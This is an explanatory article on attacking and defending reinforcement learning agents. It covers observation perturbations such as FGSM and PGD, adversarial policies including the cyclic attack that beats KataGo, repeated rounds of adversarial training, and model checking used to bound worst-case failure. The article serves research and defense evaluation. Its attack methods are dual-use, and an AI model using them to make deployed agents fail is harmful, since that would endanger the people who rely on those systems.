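# Formally checking whether defenses against adversarial policies actually hold

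## Agents, attacks, defenses and what it means for a defense to hold

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually learns to favor actions that bring more reward. Researchers and companies have used it for games, robot control and parts of automated driving. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 86 studies, dates the first attacks on such agents to 2017, when researchers found that crafted inputs could make a trained agent misbehave. Many defenses have followed. Their designers usually test them by attacking the defended agent in a few ways and reporting how well it copes. These experiments don't show whether a defense would survive attacks that nobody tried, but mathematics can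 sometimes answer that question.

### From decision process to Markov chain

This section defines its terms using a small invented example. A train is waiting to enter a stretch of single track that other trains also use. Once a minute, the agent driving it chooses between two actions, go and wait. There are four states: the track ahead is occupied, the track is clear, the train has arrived on the far side, or it has collided. Going while the track is occupied always causes a collision. Going while it is clear gets the train across with probability 0.98; otherwise, another train enters from the far end and the two collide. If the agent waits, an occupied track becomes clear within the minute with probability 0.5, and a clear track becomes occupied with probability 0.1. The agent loses 1 point for each minute it waits and 100 points for a collision.

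A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation (a list of numbers describing the state) and outputs an action.

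Suppose training has produced the sensible policy of waiting while the track is occupied and going when it is clear. Once a policy has fixed every choice in an MDP, what remains is the induced Markov chain, which is much easier to analyze than the MDP. Here, the system stays in "occupied" with probability 0.5 and moves to "clear" with probability 0.5. From "clear", it moves to "arrived" with probability 0.98 and to "collided" with probability 0.02. Let *x* be the probability of ever colliding from "occupied" and *y* the same probability from "clear". Then *y* = 0.02 and *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*, so *x* is also 0.02. The wait lasts two minutes on average, so the expected return without discounting is −2 − 0.02 × 100 = −4. A policy of always going at once induces a different chain from the same MDP, in which collision is certain and the return is −100.

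### What the attacker controls

The victim is the trained agent under attack, and its policy stays fixed after deployment. An attacker can attack it in two quite different ways.

One way to attack a policy is to change what the victim observes. Suppose the train's sensor gives 1 for an occupied track and 0 for a clear one, and the policy goes whenever the reading is below 0.5. An observation perturbation changes the reading but not the track. Researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation bound, ε. If *o* is the true observation and δ(*o*) the altered one, no single number in δ(*o*) may differ from its counterpart in *o* by more than ε. With ε = 0.4, an attacker can lower the reading for an occupied track from 1 to 0.6, and the train still waits. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can lower it to 0.4, and the train goes and hits the train already on the track.

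In the other kind of attack, the attacker leaves the victim's sensor alone and drives the other train, so the victim sees accurately what that train does. The attacker's decisions replace the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, which described ordinary traffic. The attacker can park on the single track for good, or wait until the victim sets off and then enter. A policy trained to make the victim fail through ordinary moves like these is an adversarial policy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue that this is often the more realistic danger, because a pedestrian can step into a car's camera image but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels. They model the situation as a two-player game. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP for the attacker, with the victim's behavior built into the transition probabilities. The attacker can therefore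 use reinforcement learning too. They justify the assumption of a fixed victim by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

Observation attacks have the same structure. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who manipulate the true state, observations, actions or rewards while the agent is running, and shows that the attacker's problem can be modeled as an MDP in all of these cases. An attacker may solve this optimization problem badly, and a poorly optimized attack can produce the same experimental results as a strong defense.

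A defense against one route may not help against the other. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested CAMP, a noise-based defense meant for attacks that manipulate the environment, against trained adversarial agents and found that it had no effect on them. "The agent is robust" therefore means very little without a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, know and change. Demontis and colleagues also include the attacker's goal. They distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system including its internal parameters, from black-box attackers, who only watch inputs and outputs, with gray-box attackers in between. For the train, a complete threat model might state that the attacker wants a collision, knows the 0.5 threshold, and can shift each reading by up to 0.6. Attackers who tamper with the training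 data or rewards are a separate problem, because the victim here has finished training.

### Defenses in training and at run time

Some defenses change the policy itself. The most common is adversarial training, in which developers retrain the agent under simulated attacks. Other developers penalize policies during training if their actions change too easily when the input changes slightly. They can also treat training as a game and look for a policy that does well against the strongest adversary. Demontis and colleagues describe adversarial training as heuristic, without formal guarantees, and the game-based methods as more principled but computationally demanding.

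A reactive defense is a component that works at run time. It detects an attack or repairs the observation before the victim acts on it. A denoiser, for example, tries to restore the original reading. Developers can add a reactive defense to a policy they have already frozen, but it requires extra computation at every step, which can slow a system that has to respond in real time. It can also make mistakes of its own. Hybrid designs combine both kinds of defense.

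Suppose the railway has seen the attack that lowers the reading from 1 to 0.4, and it installs a detector that flags any reading between 0.38 and 0.42 and makes the train wait. The old attack now fails every time. But an attacker who knows about the detector can lower the reading by 0.55 instead of 0.6, so the sensor shows 0.45 and the train goes. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or trained against the whole system, including its defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies agents that browse the web, makes the same distinction. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defense, while its adaptive attacker knows the mechanism and the decision rules but not the network's weights, and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. The distinction rests on an old security principle that a defense should still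 work when the attacker knows how it works.

Defenses tested more gently have a poor record. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where this research began. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defenses are "quickly shown to be incorrect". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defenses from leading conferences, even though the original evaluations had already tried to use adaptive attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that academic work on language models still tends to test defenses against fixed attacks. An adaptive test is better than a non-adaptive one, but it covers only the adaptive attacks that somebody thought of.

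### Model checking and PCTL

Model checking instead uses a program to analyze a model of a system exhaustively and compute whether a precisely stated property holds, or with what probability. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, calls this exhaustiveness the method's traditional strength because it can find rare corner cases or prove that there are none, whereas simulation only samples the system's behavior. Solving the two equations for *x* and *y* above was model checking by hand. The same calculation on real benchmarks involves thousands or millions of states, and scale is the method's long-standing difficulty.

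The property has to be in a formal language, and for probabilistic systems a common choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its formulas describe paths, that is, single runs of the system from state to state. A path formula is either true or false of any one run, and the operator P gives the probability of the runs for which it is true. Three operators do most of the work: F means "eventually", G means "always", and U means "until". The probability of ever colliding is

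P(F collision),

which is 0.02 for the train. A formula can also include a time limit and a threshold. The manual of the model checker PRISM, in PRISM's *Property specification*, has the example P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ], which is true if the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units is below 0.1. Where a model still contains open choices, a single probability no longer exists, and the checker returns the lowest and highest values that any way of making those choices could produce, written Pmin and Pmax.

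The second property concerns order. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, trained three agents to drive three trains to their stations, with a 5% chance that a train has to stop because of a malfunction. One of their properties is that train 2 arrives before train 1:

P(¬train1 arrives U train2 arrives).

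This is the probability that train 2 eventually arrives and train 1 does not arrive before it. The formula also holds if train 1 never arrives or if both trains arrive in the same step. For the trained agents, the probability without any attack was 0.99.

The reward in this benchmark does not depend on that order. The agents receive a penalty of 100 if there is a collision or if time runs out before all the trains have arrived. Otherwise the penalty is 100 minus the number of arrived trains minus the time left. If all three arrive with four steps to spare, the penalty is 100 − 3 − 4 = 93, whichever train came first. An attack that swapped the order of trains 1 and 2 without delaying the last arrival would not change the return, so anyone who judged a defense by the return would miss it. According to Gross and colleagues, researchers had until then measured agents with denoisers by the drop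 in return.

They go further and say that rewards are not sufficient for properties of this kind, which is too strong if it means all possible rewards. A designer could give a reward of 1, once, when train 2 arrives and train 1 has not arrived earlier. The expected total reward would then equal the probability in the formula, provided the state records which trains have arrived. But someone has to think of that reward and compute its expected value separately, because the return the agents were trained on does not provide it.

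### One attack and every attack

In the earlier single-track example, with the original policy and no detector, suppose the attacker has ε = 0.6 and the track starts occupied.

| Attack | What the train does | Probability of collision | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waits, then goes when the track is clear | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Raise every reading by 0.6 | Waits forever | 0 | 0 |
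| Lower every reading by 0.6 | Goes at once | 1 | 0 |

Someone who tested only the second row would correctly report that the attack fails to cause collisions and that the train is a little safer than before. But that result would be useless for predicting the third row, where an attacker with the same strength causes a collision every time.

Let *p*(δ) be the probability that the defended system fails under an attack δ, and let Δ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. A particular attack δ fails if *p*(δ) is acceptably low, but the defense holds only if *p*(δ) is acceptably low for every δ in Δ. Whether it holds therefore depends on the worst-case probability *p\**, the highest value of *p*(δ) over Δ. Testing any one attack in Δ gives a lower bound on *p\**, because the worst attack is at least as likely to cause a failure. A proof that covers all of Δ gives an upper bound.

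One successful attack is therefore enough to refute a claim of robustness. A failed attack gives a lower bound near zero, which adds almost no information. Repeating the same attack does not help much. If it wins none of a thousand games, we can say with 95% confidence that it wins less than about 0.3% of the time, but we learn nothing about the other attacks in Δ. Computing *p*(δ) exactly with a model checker has the same limitation, because the result applies only to the attack δ.

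An upper bound needs a different argument, one that covers every allowed attack. Suppose the railway discards its narrow detector and lets the train go only on readings below 0.1. An attacker with ε = 0.6 can lower the reading for an occupied track only to 0.4, so the train never enters an occupied track, and the probability of collision is at most 0.02 under every allowed attack, including adaptive attacks and those nobody has invented yet. Doing nothing is also an allowed attack and gives 0.02, so 0.02 is also a lower bound and *p\** is exactly 0.02.

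However, that result covers only collisions caused by changes to the sensor readings. The same attacker can raise the reading for a clear track from 0 to 0.2 and keep the train waiting forever, so the defense fails completely for arrivals even though it holds for collisions. If the attacker drives the other train instead, it can enter the track every time the victim sets off, which makes the probability of collision 1 even though every sensor reading is correct.

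Gaps of this size also occur in trained networks. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained a taxi agent that never ran out of fuel with a passenger on board when it was not under attack. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts each input by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's loss. With ε = 2, the probability of running out of fuel with a passenger stayed at 0.00. An attack on the fuel reading alone raised it to 0.25. A model checker then considered every possible change of up to 2 in the fuel reading and found a worst-case probability of 1.00. FGSM could alter the whole observation and the model checker only the fuel reading, so the comparison, if anything, favors FGSM. This example supports the paper's view that resistance to a single attack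 is "a weak statement about robustness".

It also shows that knowing the network does not by itself make an attack the worst case. FGSM is a white-box attack, since it needs the network's weights, but here it caused none of the harm that was possible. Demontis and colleagues say that the white-box setting provides upper bounds on how far performance can fall, which is true only for the best possible white-box attack.

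The bounds swap direction when researchers measure return instead of the probability of failure. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes robust reinforcement learning as the search for a policy π that achieves max over π of min over δ of *J*(π, δ), where *J* is the expected return under a disturbance δ. For a fixed policy, only the inner minimum remains. An attack shows that this minimum is no higher than the return the victim gets under that attack. A certificate, which is a proved bound on a policy's actions or return that covers every attack in a stated set, can show that the minimum is no lower than some guaranteed value, which puts an upper bound on harm.

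*CROP* (2021), an early certification method for reinforcement learning, offered such guarantees as a way to end the "repeated game between attackers and defenders", and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) gives much the same reason. How informative a guarantee is depends on how close the two bounds are. *CROP* reports that its certified returns are close to the returns under attack. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with tampered training data, agents did far better under the tested attacks than the certificate guaranteed. The paper attributes this gap to the certificate being a conservative, worst-case measure. That may well be right, but weak attacks would produce the same gap, and the two numbers alone are not enough to determine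 the cause.

Solving the attacker's problem exactly gives the greatest harm an attacker can do, leaving no gap between the upper and lower bounds. In a game between agents, this means finding the best response, which is the opponent policy that does the most harm to a fixed victim. The victim's exploitability is how much the best response gains beyond the value of the game. Exact solutions need a complete model of the environment that is small enough to search. For the large neural network policies that people most want to defend, there is often no such model, and the evidence then consists of the attacks that have been tried.

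## Experiments with adversarial opponents

Researchers usually test a victim by training an adversarial policy against it and counting how often the adversary wins. Retraining the victim typically stops the opponent the developers already have, but a newly trained opponent then beats the retrained victim.

### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues set this pattern in 2019 with two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. In others, the robots take penalty kicks or wrestle. Another team had trained the victims for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which they practiced against older versions of their opponents. This training should make an agent hard to surprise, because it faces an opponent in every game.

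The researchers froze the victim and trained its opponent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving a reward only at the end of each game: positive for a win, negative for a loss or draw. The attacker could play the victim any number of times but had no access to its network. Training took 20 million time steps, under 3% of the number used to train the victims, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

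In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check whether the runner would fall over in front of any unfamiliar opponent, Gleave and colleagues also tested it against a blocker that did nothing and one that moved at random. Each won less than 1% of games. (In the penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50%, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the failures there.) They then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%, but it beat the adversarial policy 99% of the time. The adversarial policy had therefore been winning almost entirely through what the runner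 observed rather than by physically blocking it.

The attack didn't work against every victim. Among three humanoid sumo wrestlers, one fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle an attacker that knelt in the middle of the ring. Attackers won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. Attackers also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these victims were safer because they observed only 15 numbers describing the attacker's body, compared with 24 for humanoids. That is plausible, but a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, and a badly trained attacker would have had the same low win rate.

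Gleave and colleagues next retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against this blocker lost its ability to handle normal ones. Including normal blockers in the training helped, but they still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new attackers won at least as often as the old one had, but they did so by lying flat and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this change somewhat encouraging, since retraining seemed to have removed the runner's tendency to fall over untouched.

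### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the current position. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, measures how much it searches.

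The attackers had gray-box access: they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained an opponent on games against a frozen KataGo, learning only from the opponent's own moves. Like KataGo, the opponent used a tree search, but its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. An untrained opponent would learn little from losing every game to a superhuman player, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent's win rate rose.

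The first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With the rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

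When the attack was repeated on the defended program, the new opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It used an unrelated method, the cyclic attack, in which the opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

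This attack also worked against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting against KataGo without the passing rule. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games, yet it loses to human amateurs. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo by the original estimate and 10% by a later one.

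Keeping a network private would have given little protection. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. More worryingly, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, playing unaided, won over 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Three attempts at a defense

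KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

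The defense might only have needed more work. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested two later KataGo networks that had more than twice as much of this training, along with two other defenses. The table gives the results against newly trained attackers, which always used 600 visits per move. The training compute listed for each attacker includes that of any earlier attacker it started from.

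| Defense | Attacker's training, GPU-days | As share of victim's training | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 1,865 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
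| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training, ninth victim | 1,401 | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Iterated training, ninth victim | 1,401 | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Iterated training, ninth victim | 7,337 | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Iterated training, ninth victim | 7,337 | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

**Hand-built positions.** The attacker in the first row found a new way to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing, in a position where KataGo needed to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, so the recapture was illegal, and a group of the attacker's that had looked dead survived. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic one to KataGo's training.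 Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 cyclic attacker for roughly another 290 GPU-days, and it beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

**Iterated adversarial training.** Tseng and colleagues trained a victim to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new victim, and did this nine times. Each victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the previous attacker and the rest against itself, to stay good at ordinary Go. Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits. The ninth victim also beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, trained against that victim, won 42% of games even when the victim used 65,536 visits.

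The team also trained a separate attacker that, like a real attacker, had never played the first eight victims. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% as much compute as the victim's training. That percentage understates the attack's compute relative to the defense's, because most of the victim's compute went into learning Go. The nine rounds used about 6,600 GPU-days on top of the original network's training, and the separate attacker used about a fifth of that.

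KataGo's developer had suggested that the vulnerability came from convolutional networks, which process a board through small local patches and might misjudge a group that stretches across it. Transformers can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer from scratch, using 563 GPU-days, and estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attacker, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After about 410 GPU-days of retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is so high because the victim's training was short and the attacker's total includes the earlier work against KataGo. Convolution was therefore not the only cause, if it was a cause at all, though the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

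*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reports a more hopeful result for a network that alternates the two designs. It lowered the cyclic attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, whose attacker had trained against KataGo. The original attacker did even worse against the pure transformer until it was retrained.

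In July 2026 KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, and in late August the project began moving its self-play to them. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer. There appears to be no published attack trained against these networks, so nobody knows whether they share earlier networks' weakness to the cyclic attack. The project's strength ratings can't show whether they do, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and the cyclic attack went unnoticed through years of such games.

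### What a 42% win rate means

An attacker that loses more often than it wins has not shown a weakness in its victim by one formal measure, exploitability. If the players take each color equally often, two perfect players would split their games evenly, so the value of the game is a 50% win rate, and a best response always does at least that well. Winning 42% of games against the ninth victim at 65,536 visits therefore gives no positive lower bound on that victim's exploitability. The same attacker's 59% win rate at 4,096 visits does give a positive lower bound, as does the 56% win rate against the May 2024 network.

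The evidence against the ninth victim at 65,536 visits is that it loses to an opponent that examines about a hundredth as many positions per move and follows a strategy an amateur can easily refute. The amateur only has to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. Tseng and colleagues call an agent "human robust" if nobody can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. None of their defended programs met this standard, and human experts reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

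Another measure is how quickly a victim improves against an attacker when the victim is given more search. By this measure the defenses helped. The separate attacker's win rate against the ninth victim fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, whereas the original cyclic attacker had carried over easily to a KataGo with more search. Iterated training seems to have made attacks harder to produce and less general, but not eliminated them.

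### Why the old attack stops working

Once an attacker has found a weakness that wins, its training doesn't reward finding a second, so it repeats one narrow routine. The victim then needs to learn to counter only that routine, which takes little data (well under 1% of self-play games in KataGo's case). In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the victims.

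The victims did not generalize what they learned to similar positions. All nine attackers in the iterated experiment used a ring, but the rings differed in size, location, and especially the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, since the same reply works against all of the rings, but the victims had to learn the variants more or less one at a time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this. An agent that only faces opponents that play as it does may see few ring-shaped groups, so it can keep misjudging them without losing games.

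Defending against a known attack takes little compute, so developers could generate a very large collection of attacks and train against all of them. Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually work. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate took more compute against the retrained KataGo than against the original. But developers have to find the attacks first, which takes more compute than defending against them, and they have to find every kind that matters, while an attacker needs only one. Nine rounds of attack and defense did not exhaust even the variants of a single trick. The evidence so far favors the attacker, although it comes mostly from one family of Go programs. Methods such as PATROL and two-timescale training try to replace these repeated rounds with a mathematical guarantee.

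### When the search for an attack fails

The Go experiments contain several cases in which a poorly optimized attack made a defense look stronger than it was.

At 4,096 visits, the separate attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate after 1,401 GPU-days. If the team had stopped there, the ninth victim would have looked safe at that setting. The attacker from the iterated experiment, which had five times the total training and a different training history, won 59% of its games.

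Some searches got stuck before finding a strong attack. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, so a developer who stopped after any of those rounds could have reported success. But the ninth attacker later beat all of those victims, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those victims were no more robust than the ninth victim and that their attackers were caught in local optima, where every small change to a strategy makes it worse although a much better strategy exists. A successful run can also look like a failure for a while. The attacker that exploited KataGo's gift of two stones lost most of its progress when the team raised the victim's search from 128 to 256 visits too early, and recovered after they lowered it again.

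An attacker's access to the victim also affects how strong it becomes. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained attackers against 20 victims in a simulated football game. Some attackers saw only the game (black-box), while others also saw the victim's internal activations at each step (white-box). The white-box attackers did as well after 5 million time steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. A black-box search that fails after 50 million steps is therefore weaker evidence that a defense holds than it seems. Developers have full access to their own agents, so they have little reason to test only with black-box attackers.

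The attacker's reward can also limit a search for adversarial policies. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several reward functions for attacking a particular victim. They trained an attacker briefly on each, had a second language model pick the best from the training statistics, and fed it into the next round. For sumo, the rewards included penalties for tilting and bonuses for unbalancing the victim. Jiang and colleagues then identified the states in which replacing the victim's action with a random one did the most damage, and gave the attacker extra reward for exploiting them. They report higher success rates than earlier methods with fixed rewards. They describe the attack as black-box, but their attacker sees the victim's observations, which a real opponent often could not.

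*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defenses against 432 learned attackers that altered observations and differed only in their training settings. The settings that worked best against one defense often failed against another. A team that tunes its attack on the undefended agent and then reuses those settings may report that a defense is robust when the attack was just poorly tuned for it.

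Other researchers have found weaknesses that a developer would miss by testing against only one kind of opponent. A partner in a cooperative game can always ruin the result by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that avoids such sabotage. In the cooking game Overcooked, it exposed a victim that always expected to pass its partner clockwise and got stuck when the partner moved differently. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks through third parties instead of opponents. MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for game situations that a given agent handles badly, without training an attacker.

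A failed search does not show that a successful attack would take a lot of compute. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least compute with which any training method could produce an attacker that beats the victim at a chosen rate. A successful attack puts an upper limit on that number, but a failed one puts no lower limit on it, because the minimum covers every possible method and the developer has tried only a few. Computing an exact best response would settle the question, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions, far too many for that. A developer can honestly report only the search itself, including the method, the attacker's access, the number of runs and settings, the compute and the victim's search budget. For the ninth victim, one such report would correctly have given a 4% win rate after 1,401 GPU-days.

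## Experiments with corrupted observations and reactive defenses

An attacker who can change the victim's observations only has to find a small change that makes the victim choose badly, and doesn't have to learn to play the game. With access to the victim's network, the attacker can calculate such a change directly. Most reactive defenses are meant for this kind of attack.

### From one gradient step to many

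To run FGSM, the attacker feeds the true observation *o* into the victim's network and notes which action it prefers. It then defines a loss *L* that is low when the network strongly prefers that action, and calculates the gradient, which gives the effect on *L* of a small increase in each input. Finally, it moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

*õ* = *o* + ε · sign(∇ₒ *L*(π, *o*)).

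Small changes can add up across many inputs. Suppose a driving agent observes 25 numbers and its score for braking is 0.5 higher than its score for accelerating. If a change of 1 in any input shifts that difference by 0.5, moving all 25 inputs by 0.05 in the directions that favor accelerating shifts it by 25 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.625, which is more than 0.5, so the car accelerates.

FGSM relies on the gradient at *o* still being useful a distance of ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and, if the input has moved by more than ε, moves the input back to within ε of *o*.

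An attack that takes more steps is not always stronger. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and run-time defenses, includes attacks on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. On average over values of ε up to 0.05, the agent kept 79% of its normal return under FGSM and 85% under PGD. PGD may have done less harm because its steps were too small. It took ten steps of ε/10, so unless it started from a random point, it could change an input by the full ε only if the gradient for that input never changed sign. FGSM always changes each input by the full ε. Larger steps might have made PGD stronger.

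An attacker can also work without access to the victim's network. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that learns from recordings of the task, trains its own stand-in for the victim, and uses the stand-in to search for perturbations. The attacker never tests a perturbation on the real victim before using it.

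### Harm that builds up over an episode

FGSM and PGD usually aim to change the victim's current action, but a different action isn't necessarily a worse one. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) attacks messages between agents, and some of the systems it tested did better under attack than without it. The paper proposes pushing the victim toward the action it rates worst, and combines this with choosing the most influential messages and moments to attack. The combined attack did the most harm in half of the 30 scenarios tested, and simpler attacks did more harm in the other half.

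Taking the worst action at each step may not produce the worst episode. Small errors can lead the victim into situations from which it can't recover, and an attacker that looks only one step ahead has no reason to cause those errors. That may be why FGSM missed the harm that a model checker found for the taxi agent.

SA-RL (2021) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker sees the true observation, outputs a perturbation within ε, and receives the negative of the victim's reward, so it learns to lower the victim's total reward over the whole episode. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning only to choose which way to push the victim's action, then uses a gradient calculation to find a perturbation that does so. Both methods approximate an optimal attack that can be computed exactly only in small models.

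*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests these attacks on simulated walking robots, along with MAD, which changes the action as much as possible at each step. The table gives the average returns of victims with standard training.

| Task | ε | No attack | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3081 | 1763 | 79 | 823 |
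| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4662 | 4507 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5048 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5381 | 1768 | −1398 | −3107 |

Testing the Walker2d agent only with MAD would give a loss of 3%, but PA-AD causes a loss of 93%. Neither learned attack is always stronger, so a team that used only one of them could also miss a lot of harm.

Developers can train the victim against such attackers. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier methods that only made the policy respond more smoothly were not robust enough against stronger attacks, and training in alternation with a learned attacker does better. But training for robustness can make the victim perform much worse when it isn't attacked. When Li and colleagues trained the Walker2d agent this way, its lowest return under any of their attacks rose from 336 to 1270, while its return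 without an attack fell from 4662 to 2095.

They argue that this trade-off is mostly a failure of training, because in theory the same policy can be best both with and without an attacker. When the attacker is strong, training gets stuck on one of many mediocre policies that no small change improves. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an overly strong attacker makes the task unsolvable, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

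The theory, however, assumes that no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. In the single-track example, this is true for ε = 0.4, where an occupied track always gives a reading of at least 0.6 and a clear one at most 0.4. For ε = 0.6, a reading of 0.5 could come from an occupied track, where the train should wait, or a clear one, where it should go, and better training cannot remove that conflict.

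### Denoisers

A denoiser that sees only the 0.5 reading can't tell whether the track is occupied either. Denoisers therefore depend on attacked observations looking unusual, on their own or given what came before.

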